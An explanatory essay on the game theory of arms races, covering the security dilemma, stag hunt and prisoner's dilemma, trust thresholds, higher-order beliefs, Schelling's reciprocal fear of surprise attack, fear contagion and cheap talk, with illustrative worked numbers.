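# Mistaken beliefs and preemption in arms races: how two risk-averse rivals can both defect

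## The basic game: how two cautious sides can both defect

Two states are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. Each would most like neither to build it, but would find it far worse to go without while the other had it. Since neither can be sure what the other will do, both build. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. According to *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), an essay from the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, it begins when a state arms or forms new alliances for its own safety, and its neighbours feel less safe and respond with measures of their own. Yoder and Haynes, political scientists who have studied the dilemma in the laboratory, attribute it to misplaced distrust between states that mean each other no harm.

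The idea is much older than the term "security dilemma", which John Herz coined in 1950. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), listed "diffidence" among the causes of quarrel between people without a government, meaning that they attack for their own safety. Jean-Jacques Rousseau supplied the story behind the game in 1755. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at it, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the other goes after the hare. Rousseau also thought that many offensive wars were precautions by a frightened attacker, a remark that Baliga and Sjöström repeat in *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011). In 1951, Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem as Herz, stressing that no leader can know what is in another leader's mind. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), then set out the two simple games that writers on the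 subject still use.

### Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma

Each state chooses either to restrain or to arm, without seeing what the other has chosen. "Arm" here covers building, racing, cheating on an agreement or striking. Game theorists often call this "defect". The payoffs below are in arbitrary units, and higher is better. They are illustrative numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for any real pair of states.

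| Own choice | Rival's choice | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 1 | 1 |
| Arm | Restrain | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Arm | Arm | 0 | 0 |
| Restrain | Arm | −2 | −2 |

Only one number differs between the two games: what a state gets by arming alone. In the stag hunt, arming against a restrained rival pays 0.5, which is less than the 1 from mutual restraint. A state in that position wants to do whatever the other side does. In the prisoner's dilemma, arming alone pays 1.5, so a state does better by arming whether the rival restrains or not. Trust is beside the point there. Even a state that could read its rival's mind and found only goodwill would arm, at least if the two meet only once. (If they meet again and again, each can punish the other next time, and Jervis treats that case much like the stag hunt.)

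The claim that two peaceful states can stumble into an arms race therefore depends on the stag hunt being the right description. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) give the general form of the game in their survey *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. They set the payoff from mutual restraint at 1 and from mutual arming at 0. A state that arms alone gets *g*, conventionally called the first-strike advantage, and a state that restrains alone gets −*l*, where *l* is called the second-strike disadvantage. The game is a stag hunt as long as *g* is below 1 and *l* is above 0. In the table, *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 2. They also warn that some authors use "security dilemma" for the prisoner's dilemma, which has caused a fair amount of confusion.

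It can be hard to tell which game a government thinks it is in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain. If Russia built and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and a good deal of money would be gone. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that its writer never considered the possibility that neither side would build. Without that case, it is hard to tell which game the writer had in mind, because the two games differ in whether a state prefers mutual restraint to an advantage of its own.

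Philosophers have had the same argument about Hobbes. John Rawls, Brian Barry and David Gauthier all read Hobbes's state of nature, the condition of people without a government, as a prisoner's dilemma. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues for the stag hunt, also called the assurance game. Moehler also shows how one game can turn into the other. Suppose someone gains 4 from honest cooperation and 6 from cheating unnoticed, but loses 2 if caught cheating. If they are sure of getting away with it, they face a prisoner's dilemma. With a 3/8 chance of being caught, cheating is worth only 3 on average, so cooperation is better against a partner who cooperates.

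States may also differ in character, and a state usually cannot be certain what kind of rival it has. A security-seeker has stag-hunt payoffs and refrains from arming if it is confident enough that the other side will too. A committed aggressor arms no matter what it expects the other side to do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call these the "normal" and "bad" types.

Baliga and Sjöström separate the payoffs into the cost of acting aggressively, the gain from being on the offensive (greed) and the loss from being caught on the defensive (fear). The stag hunt in the table has a cost of 1, a greed of 0.5 and a fear of 3, all measured against mutual restraint. If a state's cost lies between its greed and its fear, it matches what it expects from its rival. If the cost is lower than the greed, the state is aggressive whatever its rival does. If the cost is higher than the fear, the state shows restraint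 whatever its rival does. A security-seeker may therefore be tempted to exploit a restrained rival, but the cost of aggression outweighs the gain.

Whether a rival is greedy or insecure matters for policy. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state. It is harder to know how to deal with an insecure state, since when one side gets stronger, the other can become more afraid.

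### How much doubt is too much

Let *p* be the probability that the rival arms. Restraint pays 1 if the rival restrains and −2 if it arms, which averages out to 1 − 3*p*. Arming pays 0.5 if the rival restrains and 0 if it arms, an average of 0.5 − 0.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2. A security-seeker with these payoffs should therefore restrain if it sees less than a 20% chance that its rival will arm, and arm if it sees more. That dividing line is the trust threshold. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive it for any stag hunt:

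trust threshold = 1 / (1 + *l* / (1 − *g*))

A state that arms against a rival that would have shown restraint loses 1 − *g*, here 0.5, compared with showing restraint too. A state that shows restraint against a rival that arms loses *l*, here 2. The second loss is four times the first, so restraint is the better choice only if the odds that the rival will also show restraint are better than four to one, a probability above 80%. With these numbers, a state that is 75% sure of its rival's restraint still does better on average by arming.

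Much of Jervis's article is about what moves this threshold, although he ranks outcomes and uses no formula. He gives the most weight to the fear of being exploited, which is *l*. A hunter who will starve without a meal today is likely to chase the hare even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. With *l* at 20, the threshold falls to 2.4%. Large or well-protected states can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, with strong powers on every side, felt that it had to act early.

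The same logic suggests a remedy, which is to reduce the loss from being left behind. Jervis gives the example of white residents of Rhodesia in the 1970s, who might all have been willing to stay if most of the others stayed. But nobody wanted to be among the last to leave and get the worst price for their property. A proposed guarantee of fair payment for those who left would have made them more likely to stay, because waiting would have been less risky. In the table, cutting *l* from 2 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 20% to 50%. A larger gain from arming alone lowers it. With *l* at 2, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the threshold to under 5%.

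Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when both sides' doubt about each other's character is below the threshold, the game has two stable outcomes (they set aside an unstable mixture of the two). In one, security-seekers restrain. In the other, they arm because each expects the other to, and neither can gain by restraining alone. Low doubt therefore makes peace possible, but something else has to make both sides expect it. When either side's doubt is above the threshold, only the armed outcome is left.

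This analysis assumes that both sides move without seeing each other's choice. If one state moves first and the other sees its choice, the first mover need not worry that a peaceful rival will arm out of fear. It also cannot gain from arming alone, because the rival will match it. With the payoffs in the table, the first mover's threshold rises from 20% to a third. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that taking turns generally helps peace, as long as the second mover rarely misreads the first mover's action.

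### What each side thinks the other thinks

The probability *p* includes both the chance that the rival is a committed aggressor and the chance that it is a security-seeker that arms out of fear. To estimate the second chance, a state has to consider what its rival thinks of it.

A first-order belief is what one side thinks the other wants or will do, such as "we think they are peaceful." A second-order belief is what one side thinks the other believes about it, such as "we think they think we are planning an attack." Economists call beliefs of the second order and above higher-order beliefs.

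Second-order beliefs can be enough to start an arms race. Suppose everyone knows that state A is a security-seeker, but A thinks there is a 30% chance that state B is an aggressor, and B knows this. A arms because 30% is above its threshold of 20%. Even if B is also a security-seeker, it arms because it knows A will. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that peace requires trust on both sides.

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that are unsure whether military technology favours the attacker, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, or the defender, which would make it a stag hunt. In one version, the first country observes the true state exactly, and the second gets a reading that may be off by a tiny amount at most. A country whose reading is inside the stag-hunt range by more than that amount is certain that the game is a stag hunt.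 If the margin is more than twice that amount, it is also certain that the other country is certain, and each further step adds another level of certainty about the other's certainty. No reading gives certainty at every level. Provided that arming is not too risky, both countries always arm. A country that cannot rule out a prisoner's dilemma arms, so a country with a slightly safer reading also arms because its rival might be in that position, and the same reasoning extends to every safer reading.

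Nobody supposes that cabinets reason through an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Acharya and Ramsay offer it as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them. For most practical purposes, it is enough to consider the first two levels.

### Preemption and prevention

People often confuse two reasons for acting first. Preemption means acting because the other side seems about to act. Prevention means acting now because the other side will be stronger later. Thucydides' account of how the Peloponnesian War began, as Baliga and Sjöström retell it, has an example of each. Diplomats from Corcyra argued for preemption, telling Athens that Sparta was already preparing for war, so Athens had better begin. Diplomats from Corinth argued for prevention, telling Sparta that if it waited for an Athenian invasion, it would have to fight a stronger Athens.

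In the basic game, a security-seeker preempts when *p* rises above the threshold, and news that brings *p* back below it should prevent preemption. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told Kennedy that the Soviet leaders understood perfectly well that they could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads this as an effort to remove any reason for an American first strike.

Prevention changes the payoffs. Suppose both sides restrain today, but there is a 25% chance that the rival overtakes later and forces the −2 outcome. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.25 on average. If arming alone now would remove that danger and still be worth 0.5, arming is better even against a rival that is certain to restrain today, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, the switch happens once the chance of being overtaken exceeds one in six. Proof of the rival's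 present good intentions does not help, because the calculation already assumes that the rival restrains today. Jervis described this problem when he wrote that leaders committed to the status quo still cannot bind their successors to it.

Powell (2006) treats both kinds of conflict as commitment problems. Some arise from a first-strike advantage, and others from bargaining over stakes that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia at Munich. In either case, a state cannot credibly promise not to use an advantage once it has one. But a remedy for present fears, such as a visible stand-down of forces, may do nothing to reassure a state that fears its rival's advantage a decade from now.

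### Caution cuts both ways

So far both states have cared only about average payoffs. Real governments are often risk-averse, meaning they will give up some average payoff to avoid a chance of something bad. This might seem to favor peace. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions rational states would have some settlement that both prefer to a costly and risky fight. Powell quotes Fearon's phrase "the gamble of conflict" for what a risk-neutral or risk-averse state should want to avoid.

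In the basic game, restraint is riskier than arming because its payoff is either 1 or −2, while arming yields either 0.5 or 0.

The usual way to represent risk aversion is to pass each payoff through a curve that shrinks gains and magnifies losses before averaging. One standard curve is 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the payoff. It turns 1 into 0.63 and 0.5 into 0.39, leaves 0 unchanged, and turns −2 into −6.39. A state with this curve would give up about 0.43 units to avoid a fair coin toss for one unit, so it is only moderately cautious. It now gives up 0.24 by arming against a restrained rival and loses 6.39 by restraining against an armed one. Its trust threshold is 0.24 / (0.24 + 6.39), or 3.6%, compared with 20% for the state that cared only about averages. The cautious state needs odds of about 27 to 1 that its rival will restrain before it will do the same.

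Jervis made the same point without numbers. The more states value their security, the more they react to small threats and the more arms they want. He distinguished this from how threatening a state finds its rival. In the 1920s France was more willing than Britain to pay for extra security, and it also saw Germany as more dangerous. In the terms here, France had a lower threshold and a higher *p*, and either one would have pushed it toward arms.

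Suppose now that any arming, by one side or both, carries a 10% chance of a disaster that hits both states, such as an accident with the weapon or a crisis that gets out of control. The disaster gives each state a payoff of −5 in place of what it would otherwise have got. These numbers are again only an illustration. The average payoff from mutual restraint is still 1, since nobody has armed. Arming alone now averages −0.05, both arming −0.5, and restraining alone −2.3. The trust threshold for a state that cares only about averages rises from 20% to 37%.

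For the risk-averse state it rises to 72%. The curve turns a payoff of −5 into about −147, so even a one-in-ten chance of disaster outweighs most of the other payoffs. That chance is the same whether one side arms or both do, so restraint does nothing to reduce it if the rival is going to arm. Arming creates the danger only when the rival would have restrained, so the fear of disaster weighs against arming only when trust would have been justified.

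Risk aversion thus cut the threshold by more than four-fifths in the plain game and nearly doubled it in the game with a shared disaster. Caution can push a government either way, depending on which choice its leaders see as riskier. Jervis also describes how caution can restrain leaders. Most know that a war sets off events nobody can predict or control, he writes, and they hesitate even when victory looks quick.

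The outcome depends on how the risks combine. Suppose each side's programme carried a separate 10% chance of disaster, so that two programmes together made 19%. The threshold for the state that cares only about averages would be 44%. The risk-averse state would hold back even against a rival that was certain to arm, because joining in would add to a danger it can hardly bear. Two such states would have nothing to fear from each other, but a committed aggressor could exploit one of them. Jervis saw a similar weakness in states that cannot tolerate a breakdown, because a rival can threaten to cause one unless it gets more.

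### Arming against a fear that is not there

In the first game, the threshold is 20% and there is no shared disaster. Each state now sees a 5% chance that the other is a committed aggressor, well below the threshold. If both knew this about each other, they could both hold back. But each wrongly believes that the other puts the chance at 30%.

State A believes its rival is almost certainly a security-seeker like itself. But it also believes that the rival sees a 30% chance of facing an aggressor, which is past the threshold at which a security-seeker arms. If the rival is instead an aggressor, it will arm too. State A therefore expects the rival to arm either way, and against a rival that arms, restraint yields −2 and arming yields 0, so State A arms. State B reasons the same way and also arms. Each ends up with 0 where it could have had 1, even though neither thought the other was likely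 to be an aggressor.

The mistake can be a mild suspicion rather than a firm conviction. State A already sees a 5% chance that its rival is a real aggressor. If it also sees about a 16% chance that a peaceful rival mistrusts it past the threshold, its total estimate of *p* reaches 20%.

Whether the false belief matters depends on the threshold. At 3.6%, the 5% alone is enough to make the risk-averse state arm, without any false belief. At 37%, the threshold when the shared disaster is included, the imagined 30% is no longer enough to make the rival arm. The false belief then does no harm, provided that each side knows the other is also worried about the disaster.

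Once both sides have armed, each takes the other's weapons as proof that its forecast was right. Officials who followed the reasoning above expected a frightened rival to arm, and it did. This tells them nothing about the rival's character, and their 5% estimate should not change, because they expected an aggressor and a frightened security-seeker to behave alike. They also won't discover that they misjudged the rival's fear, because it would have armed too if it had been as afraid as they thought.

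Other officials in the same government may instead believe that a peaceful rival would arm only one time in ten. For them, by Bayes' rule, the rival's arming should raise the probability that it is an aggressor from 5% to about 34%, which is above the threshold. They then have a first-order reason to arm, and if the other side's officials reason the same way, each side's mistaken belief that the other suspects it becomes roughly true.

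Both sides can defect without any psychological bias. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) modelled an arms race between rational states and found that a build-up rationally raises the other side's fear. Bias makes matters worse. Jervis describes a common form in which a government assumes that its rival knows it is harmless. The government concludes that only an aggressor could object to its weapons, so it takes the objection as proof of aggression. Jervis quotes the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Senator Tom Connally that any nation which thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Acheson missed the other side's fear altogether, whereas each state in the worked example overrates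 it. Both errors make an arms race more likely.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky see something similar over Taiwan. Most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. Each government says the other has changed.

In a later book, Kydd concluded from a one-shot model that tragic conflicts between two security-seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree about the one-shot game but dispute the conclusion for rivals that face each other repeatedly. Mistaking an aggressor for a security-seeker is also harmful. Jervis thinks that British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. They were guarding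 against a spiral of mutual fear, but Hitler was a committed aggressor.

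## How a small doubt can spread until everyone arms

In the last worked example, each state saw only a 5% chance of facing a committed aggressor, and both armed because each overestimated the other's suspicion. It is harder to explain why two governments would arm if each judged the other's suspicion correctly. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear of the other side's fear could grow between two rational players until both attacked. He returned to the question in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

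### Schelling's burglar

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar has a reason to fire first if he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or even if he thinks the householder expects to be shot. Schelling asked whether a temptation too weak to cause an attack by itself could grow through this cycle of suspicion. He called this a "multiplier" effect.

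He first considered a long list of probabilities: that the other side wants to attack, that it thinks I want to, that it thinks I think it wants to, and so on. He dropped the idea because each probability would be a separate guess, unconnected to the others.

He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking against its own interest, through madness or error, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. Peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. If the chance is 20% on each side, holding back is still best for both, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If it is above 50% on either side, both attack for certain. That 50% limit is the trust threshold for these payoffs. When both chances are below it, each side can see that the other has no good reason to be afraid, so fear of the other's fear doesn't add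 to the danger. A chance above the threshold is enough by itself to make the other side attack.

Schelling did find a multiplier once he let the players respond by degrees. Suppose each side relies on a warning system that can mistake a bomber for a seagull, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and trigger "retaliation" against a rival that has done nothing. Rules that reduce one kind of error increase the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. The rival sees this and acts on weaker evidence too.

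The process may settle down or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every extra point of danger from the other, a shock that would by itself have added one point on both sides ends up adding two. If each side added more than a full point, the process would not settle.

Even when the doubt stops spreading, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed to be slower to attack. Such an agreement is hard to enforce because neither side can see the rules the other uses to interpret its radar. Schelling suggested that the richer side might do better to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system.

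So Schelling's multiplier comes from faulty warning rather than from the chain of "he thinks I think" that he started with. Each side only has to watch how dangerous the other has become. With reliable warning and known risks, his rational players either stay calm or attack at once.

### Leaders who differ

Schelling's sane players all have the same payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, let payoffs differ, which brings back the chain of fear. Two leaders decide at the same moment whether to build a weapon. The payoffs are the cost, greed and fear of the basic game, here called *c*, *m* and *d*, with mutual restraint worth 0. The cost may be money, political trouble or a bad conscience. Both leaders know *m*, *d* and how costs vary among the leaders they might face, but each knows only his or her own *c*.

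Leaders whose cost is below *m* are the committed aggressors. Baliga and Sjöström assume that every cost is below *d*, so all the others are security-seekers, and nobody would stay unarmed against a rival who was certain to build. If *p* is the probability that the rival builds, a leader does better to build when

*c* < *m* + *p*(*d* − *m*)

Each leader therefore follows a cut-off rule, building if the cost is below some level and holding back if it is above. Leaders with different costs have different trust thresholds. With *d* at 10 and *m* at 0.08, a leader with a cost of 4 tolerates almost a 40% chance that the rival will arm, while a leader with a cost of 0.2 tolerates only 1.2%.

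Suppose that costs range evenly from 0 to 8. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real government. The 1% of leaders with costs below 0.08 are committed aggressors. A 1% chance of meeting one leads every leader with a cost under about 0.18 to arm, which brings the total to 2.2%, aggressors included. Against a 2.2% chance, every leader with a cost up to 0.3 arms, which makes 3.8%, and the next step gives 5.7%. Each step multiplies the previous share by 1.24 and adds one percentage point. The share passes a half at the twelfth step and reaches 100% at the fifteenth.

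Everyone arms, although 99% of leaders would have liked mutual restraint best. Each leader knows that the rival is almost certainly a security-seeker but correctly expects the rival to arm anyway. As Baliga and Sjöström note in *The Hobbesian Trap*, Hobbes similarly argued that because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, others who would be content with modest bounds have to attack as well.

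Whether the fear spreads this far depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of leaders whose cost is *c* or less. The condition is

*F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*

A leader whose cost of arming is *c*, and who expects every leader with a lower cost to arm, faces an average loss of *F*(*c*)*d* from staying unarmed. If this loss is at least *c* at every cost level, each leader has reason to arm when those with lower costs do, and the small gain *m* breaks any tie in favor of arming. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is then the only equilibrium (a set of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own), however small *m* is. In the example, *F*(*c*)*d* is 1.25*c*, so the condition holds at every cost level.

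Suppose instead that *F*(*c*) = (*c*/8)². Costs still run from 0 to 8, but low ones are rare. The condition fails for any cost below 6.4, and with *m* at 0.08 the spread stops almost at once. About 0.01% of leaders are committed aggressors, and the total share that arms is also about 0.01%. The comparison is slightly unfair because this population also has a hundredth as many aggressors as the first. The table varies the cost distribution and the share of aggressors separately. In each row *d* is 10, and the last column gives the most peaceful equilibrium.

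| How costs vary | *m* | Committed aggressors | Share that arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 0 to 8 | 0.08 | 1% | 100% |
| Evenly, 0 to 8 | 0.0008 | 0.01% | 100% |
| (*c*/8)², 0 to 8 | 0.08 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| (*c*/8)², 0 to 8 | 0.8 | 1% | 1.3% |
| Evenly, 0 to 12 | 0.08 | 0.7% | 3.8% |

In the second row, one aggressor in ten thousand leaders is enough to make everyone arm, though it takes 36 steps, while in the fourth row one in a hundred has little effect. The outcome depends on how many leaders are nearly aggressors, how many are nearly as quick to arm as those, and so on. In the last row, a sixth of leaders have costs above 10 and would never arm. Because of them, each step is smaller than the one before, and the fear dies out.

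In the rows with the squared formula, peace is possible but not assured. Everyone arming is also an equilibrium, because no cost in those rows exceeds 10. As in the basic game, peace requires something else to make both sides expect restraint.

A gap in the range of leaders' costs can also stop the spread. If the 5% of leaders in the first row whose costs lie between 0.1 and 0.5 had higher costs instead, the share of leaders who arm would be 1.25%. That danger is too small to make any of the others arm. Kydd's earlier model of rational arms races has only two kinds of state, so it always has such a gap, and rare aggressors cannot start a spiral in it.

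The uncertainty also has to be on both sides. If one leader in the first row's population had a publicly known cost above 0.18, that leader could safely restrain. The other side would know this, so everyone there except the committed aggressors could restrain too. Much the same is true when each side knows roughly what the other's cost is. If 99% of leaders had costs close to 4, the remaining 1% would not frighten the others into arming.

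### Why a leader might say "hawk"

Leaders who cannot see each other's costs could try telling each other. Economists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody "cheap talk", and Baliga and Sjöström treat an arms control treaty without an enforcer as talk of this kind. But every leader, whether or not he or she plans to arm, wants the rival to stay unarmed. Everyone would therefore send the most reassuring message available, and the listener would learn nothing from it.

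Having leaders honestly signal their costs of arming does not work either. Suppose those with low costs said "hawk" and those with high costs said "dove". Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race would certainly follow. Saying "hawk" would reveal that a leader was likely to arm, so the rival would arm in response, and the leader would wish he had said "dove".

In this solution, leaders with the lowest arming costs, including all the committed aggressors, say "dove". Leaders with high costs also say "dove", and they mean it. Only those in between say "hawk". If both leaders say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", high-cost leaders show restraint and low-cost leaders arm.

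Solving the equations for the first population in the table gives dividing lines at costs of about 1.12 and 1.58, so about 14% of leaders are insincere doves, 6% are hawks and 80% are sincere doves. The next table gives each strategy's average payoff for three leaders. All the payoffs are losses, so the one nearest zero is the best.

| Leader's cost | Say "hawk" | Say "dove", then arm regardless | Say "dove" and trust a dove |
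|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.47 | −0.44 | −1.42 |
| 1.4 | −1.32 | −1.34 | −1.48 |
| 4 | −3.77 | −3.94 | −1.63 |

The leader with a cost of 0.5 gains by posing as a dove, because the 80% of leaders who are sincere doves will then stay unarmed, and arming against an unarmed rival brings the gain *m*. The leader with a cost of 1.4 cares less about that gain than about not having to pay for weapons. If this leader says "hawk", there is a 6% chance that the rival does too, and then neither has to arm. Trusting a dove is too dangerous, since about 15% of those who say "dove" are lying. The leader with a cost of 4 finds arming so expensive that trust is worth the risk. The middling leaders most want to know what the rival will do, so that they can do the same, and saying "hawk" gives them that certainty.

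Once the middling leaders have identified themselves, two leaders who exchange dovish messages can each rule out that the other is one of them. This leaves a gap in the chain of fear, so fear no longer spreads from the leaders below the gap to the sincere doves above it.

Without talk, both sides in this example always arm. With talk, both restrain about 65% of the time, one arms alone 22% of the time, and both arm 13% of the time, so talk helps a lot but leaves a substantial risk. Baliga and Sjöström's main result, that talk can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero, requires committed aggressors to be far rarer than 1%. If one in ten thousand players is a committed aggressor, both sides restrain about 95% of the time, both arm about 1% of the time, and in the remaining cases an insincere dove arms against a sincere one. No cheap-talk equilibrium can remove that last risk without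 making an arms race certain, because an aggressor will not reveal himself.

Talk is not guaranteed to work even in their model. There is always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. In another, they listen but end up at peace only about half the time when aggressors are very rare. And if the danger comes from false alarms, as in Schelling's model, information about the other side's preferences does not remove it.

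Acharya and Ramsay reached a gloomier conclusion. In their model, two countries read the same military situation slightly differently, and letting them talk before acting often fails to make cooperation possible. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) recall their earlier result that extremists outside both governments can set off a spiral of fear by sending hawkish messages.

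The historical cases in Baliga and Sjöström (2004) are suggestive at best. They treat Britain's approach to Germany in 1912, including Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday", as sincere dovishness. They treat Hitler as an insincere dove in 1935, when he accepted a naval accord that limited his fleet to 35% of Britain's. Their hawk is Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it. These labels come from hindsight, and the cases cannot show whether any of the three men chose his words for the reasons in the model.

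### Missing messages and small errors

Two other lines of work find the same failure without assuming leaders with very different costs. In Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), players know almost everything about their situation and still cannot cooperate. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, uses a version with two generals. If the enemy is weak, each general gets 1 from a joint attack, −2 from attacking alone, and 0 from staying put. If the enemy is strong, any attack yields −2. Attacking here is like restraint in an arms race, since it is best for both generals if they do it together but ruinous for one who does it alone.

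Only the first general learns whether the enemy is weak. If the enemy is weak, his computer sends a message to the second general, whose computer automatically confirms it. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, the generals may well exchange dozens before one does. Each then knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

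The generals still do not attack. A second general who has received nothing thinks the enemy is almost certainly strong, and stays put. A first general who sent one message and got no reply cannot tell whether his message or the confirmation was lost. The chance that it was his message is slightly more than half, and in that case the second general is staying put. He would need to be two-thirds sure that the other will attack before attacking himself, so he stays put too. A second general who received one message, confirmed it and heard no more is in the same position, because there is a better than even chance that the first general never got the confirmation. The same reasoning extends step by step to every possible number of messages.

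*Faulty Communication* later found that the conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. But in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both sides in the same way, and coordination becomes possible as long as messages rarely fail. The back-and-forth of messages is therefore part of the problem, since it always leaves one side a step behind the other.

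Carlsson and van Damme (1993) removed the messages in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In their "global games", each player sees the payoffs with a small error and so cannot be sure what the other has seen. As the errors shrink towards zero, only one of the stag hunt's two outcomes remains, even though both are possible when there is no error at all. Game theorists call it the risk-dominant outcome. In symmetric games like the ones here, it is the outcome where each player makes the choice that is better if the rival is equally likely to restrain or to arm.

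Doubt spreads until both states arm if the trust threshold is below 50%, while both restrain if it is above. The threshold was 20% in the basic game and 3.6% for the risk-averse state, so under these conditions both would arm. With a shared 10% chance of disaster, the risk-averse state's threshold rose to 72%, and a pair of such states would restrain. A global game can therefore lead to peace or an arms race depending on the payoffs, so it is less fatalistic than it sounds in Rubinstein's story.

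### More weapons, more or less peace

Schelling's fear of surprise appears again in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008). In each period of the model, two armed groups each choose whether to keep the peace or attack, and an attack by either starts a war. Let *V* be the value of lasting peace to each side, *F* the payoff from launching a surprise attack, *S* the payoff from suffering one, and *W* the payoff if both attack at once.

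When both groups see the situation the same way, peace can last as long as *V* is at least *F*. Peace then depends only on the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour, which Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the predatory motive. As in the usual argument for deterrence, more weapons on both sides always help peace because they make war worse for everyone, including the attacker.

Peace is harder to sustain if each group has its own slightly inaccurate reading of how much peace is worth. Even when the errors are tiny, peace between equally armed groups then requires *V* to exceed *F* + (*W* − *S*). The extra term, *W* − *S*, is the preemptive motive, or how much a group saves by attacking at the same time as its rival rather than being caught by surprise. The possibility of a surprise attack keeps the two groups at war, even though such attacks on peaceful groups almost never happen when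 the errors are small.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10.

| Weapons on both sides | *F* | *W* | *S* | Peace needs *V* above, same information | Peace needs *V* above, separate information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Heavier | 5 | 1 | −6 | 5 | 12 |
| Catastrophic | −20 | −21 | −22 | −20 | −19 |

In the middle row, the heavier weapons make a surprise attack less profitable, but peace collapses when the groups have separate information, because being the victim is so much worse. In the bottom row, it hardly matters who strikes first, and peace is safe. Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer this as a reason why nuclear weapons may have helped prevent direct war between the superpowers, while semi-automatic rifles seem to have contributed to civil wars in Africa.

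The shape of this result depends on the assumption that the difference in damage between attacking together and being surprised is smallest when arsenals are very large. A large nuclear force that a first strike could destroy on the ground would not fit that assumption, and it could be as destabilising as the weapons in the middle row. The model also takes the size of the arsenals as given, so it explains when armed groups fight but not why they bought the weapons.

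Inequality between the groups can also help. Peace requires the product of the two sides' margins of *V* over *F* to exceed the product of their preemptive motives. Suppose *V* is 10 and two equal groups each have an *F* of 7 and a preemptive motive of 4. The product of the margins is 9 and the product of the motives is 16, so they fight. If one group becomes much stronger, its *F* might rise to 9 while its rival's falls to 5. Both preemptive motives might fall to 1, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain from striking first. The products are then 5 and 1, and peace can hold. But if the stronger side's *F* rises above 10, it attacks, so the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive.

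The same reasoning applies to peacekeepers who arrive late. When both groups have the same information, the promise of a late intervention always makes war more likely, because it shortens the suffering that deters an attacker. When each group has its own information, the promise also reduces the losses of a group caught by surprise, so there is less need to strike first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel expect late intervention to help most where the first attacker's advantage would otherwise keep growing.

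### How much rests on the assumptions

Every model of contagion here assumes that arming becomes more attractive as the rival becomes more likely to arm, which makes the two sides' choices what economists call strategic complements. Baliga and Sjöström examine disputes over territory in which one side can seize land and leave the other to concede or fight. If conflict would do both sides great harm, a side that expects its rival to push forward has more reason to hold back, as in the game of chicken. Fear then makes a side more cautious, and aggression results from too little fear. Some risk-averse states in the basic game were also in this position. They would not arm even against an armed rival, because each extra programme added a separate chance of disaster. Fear of a rival would not lead these states to arm, so it could not spread through them.

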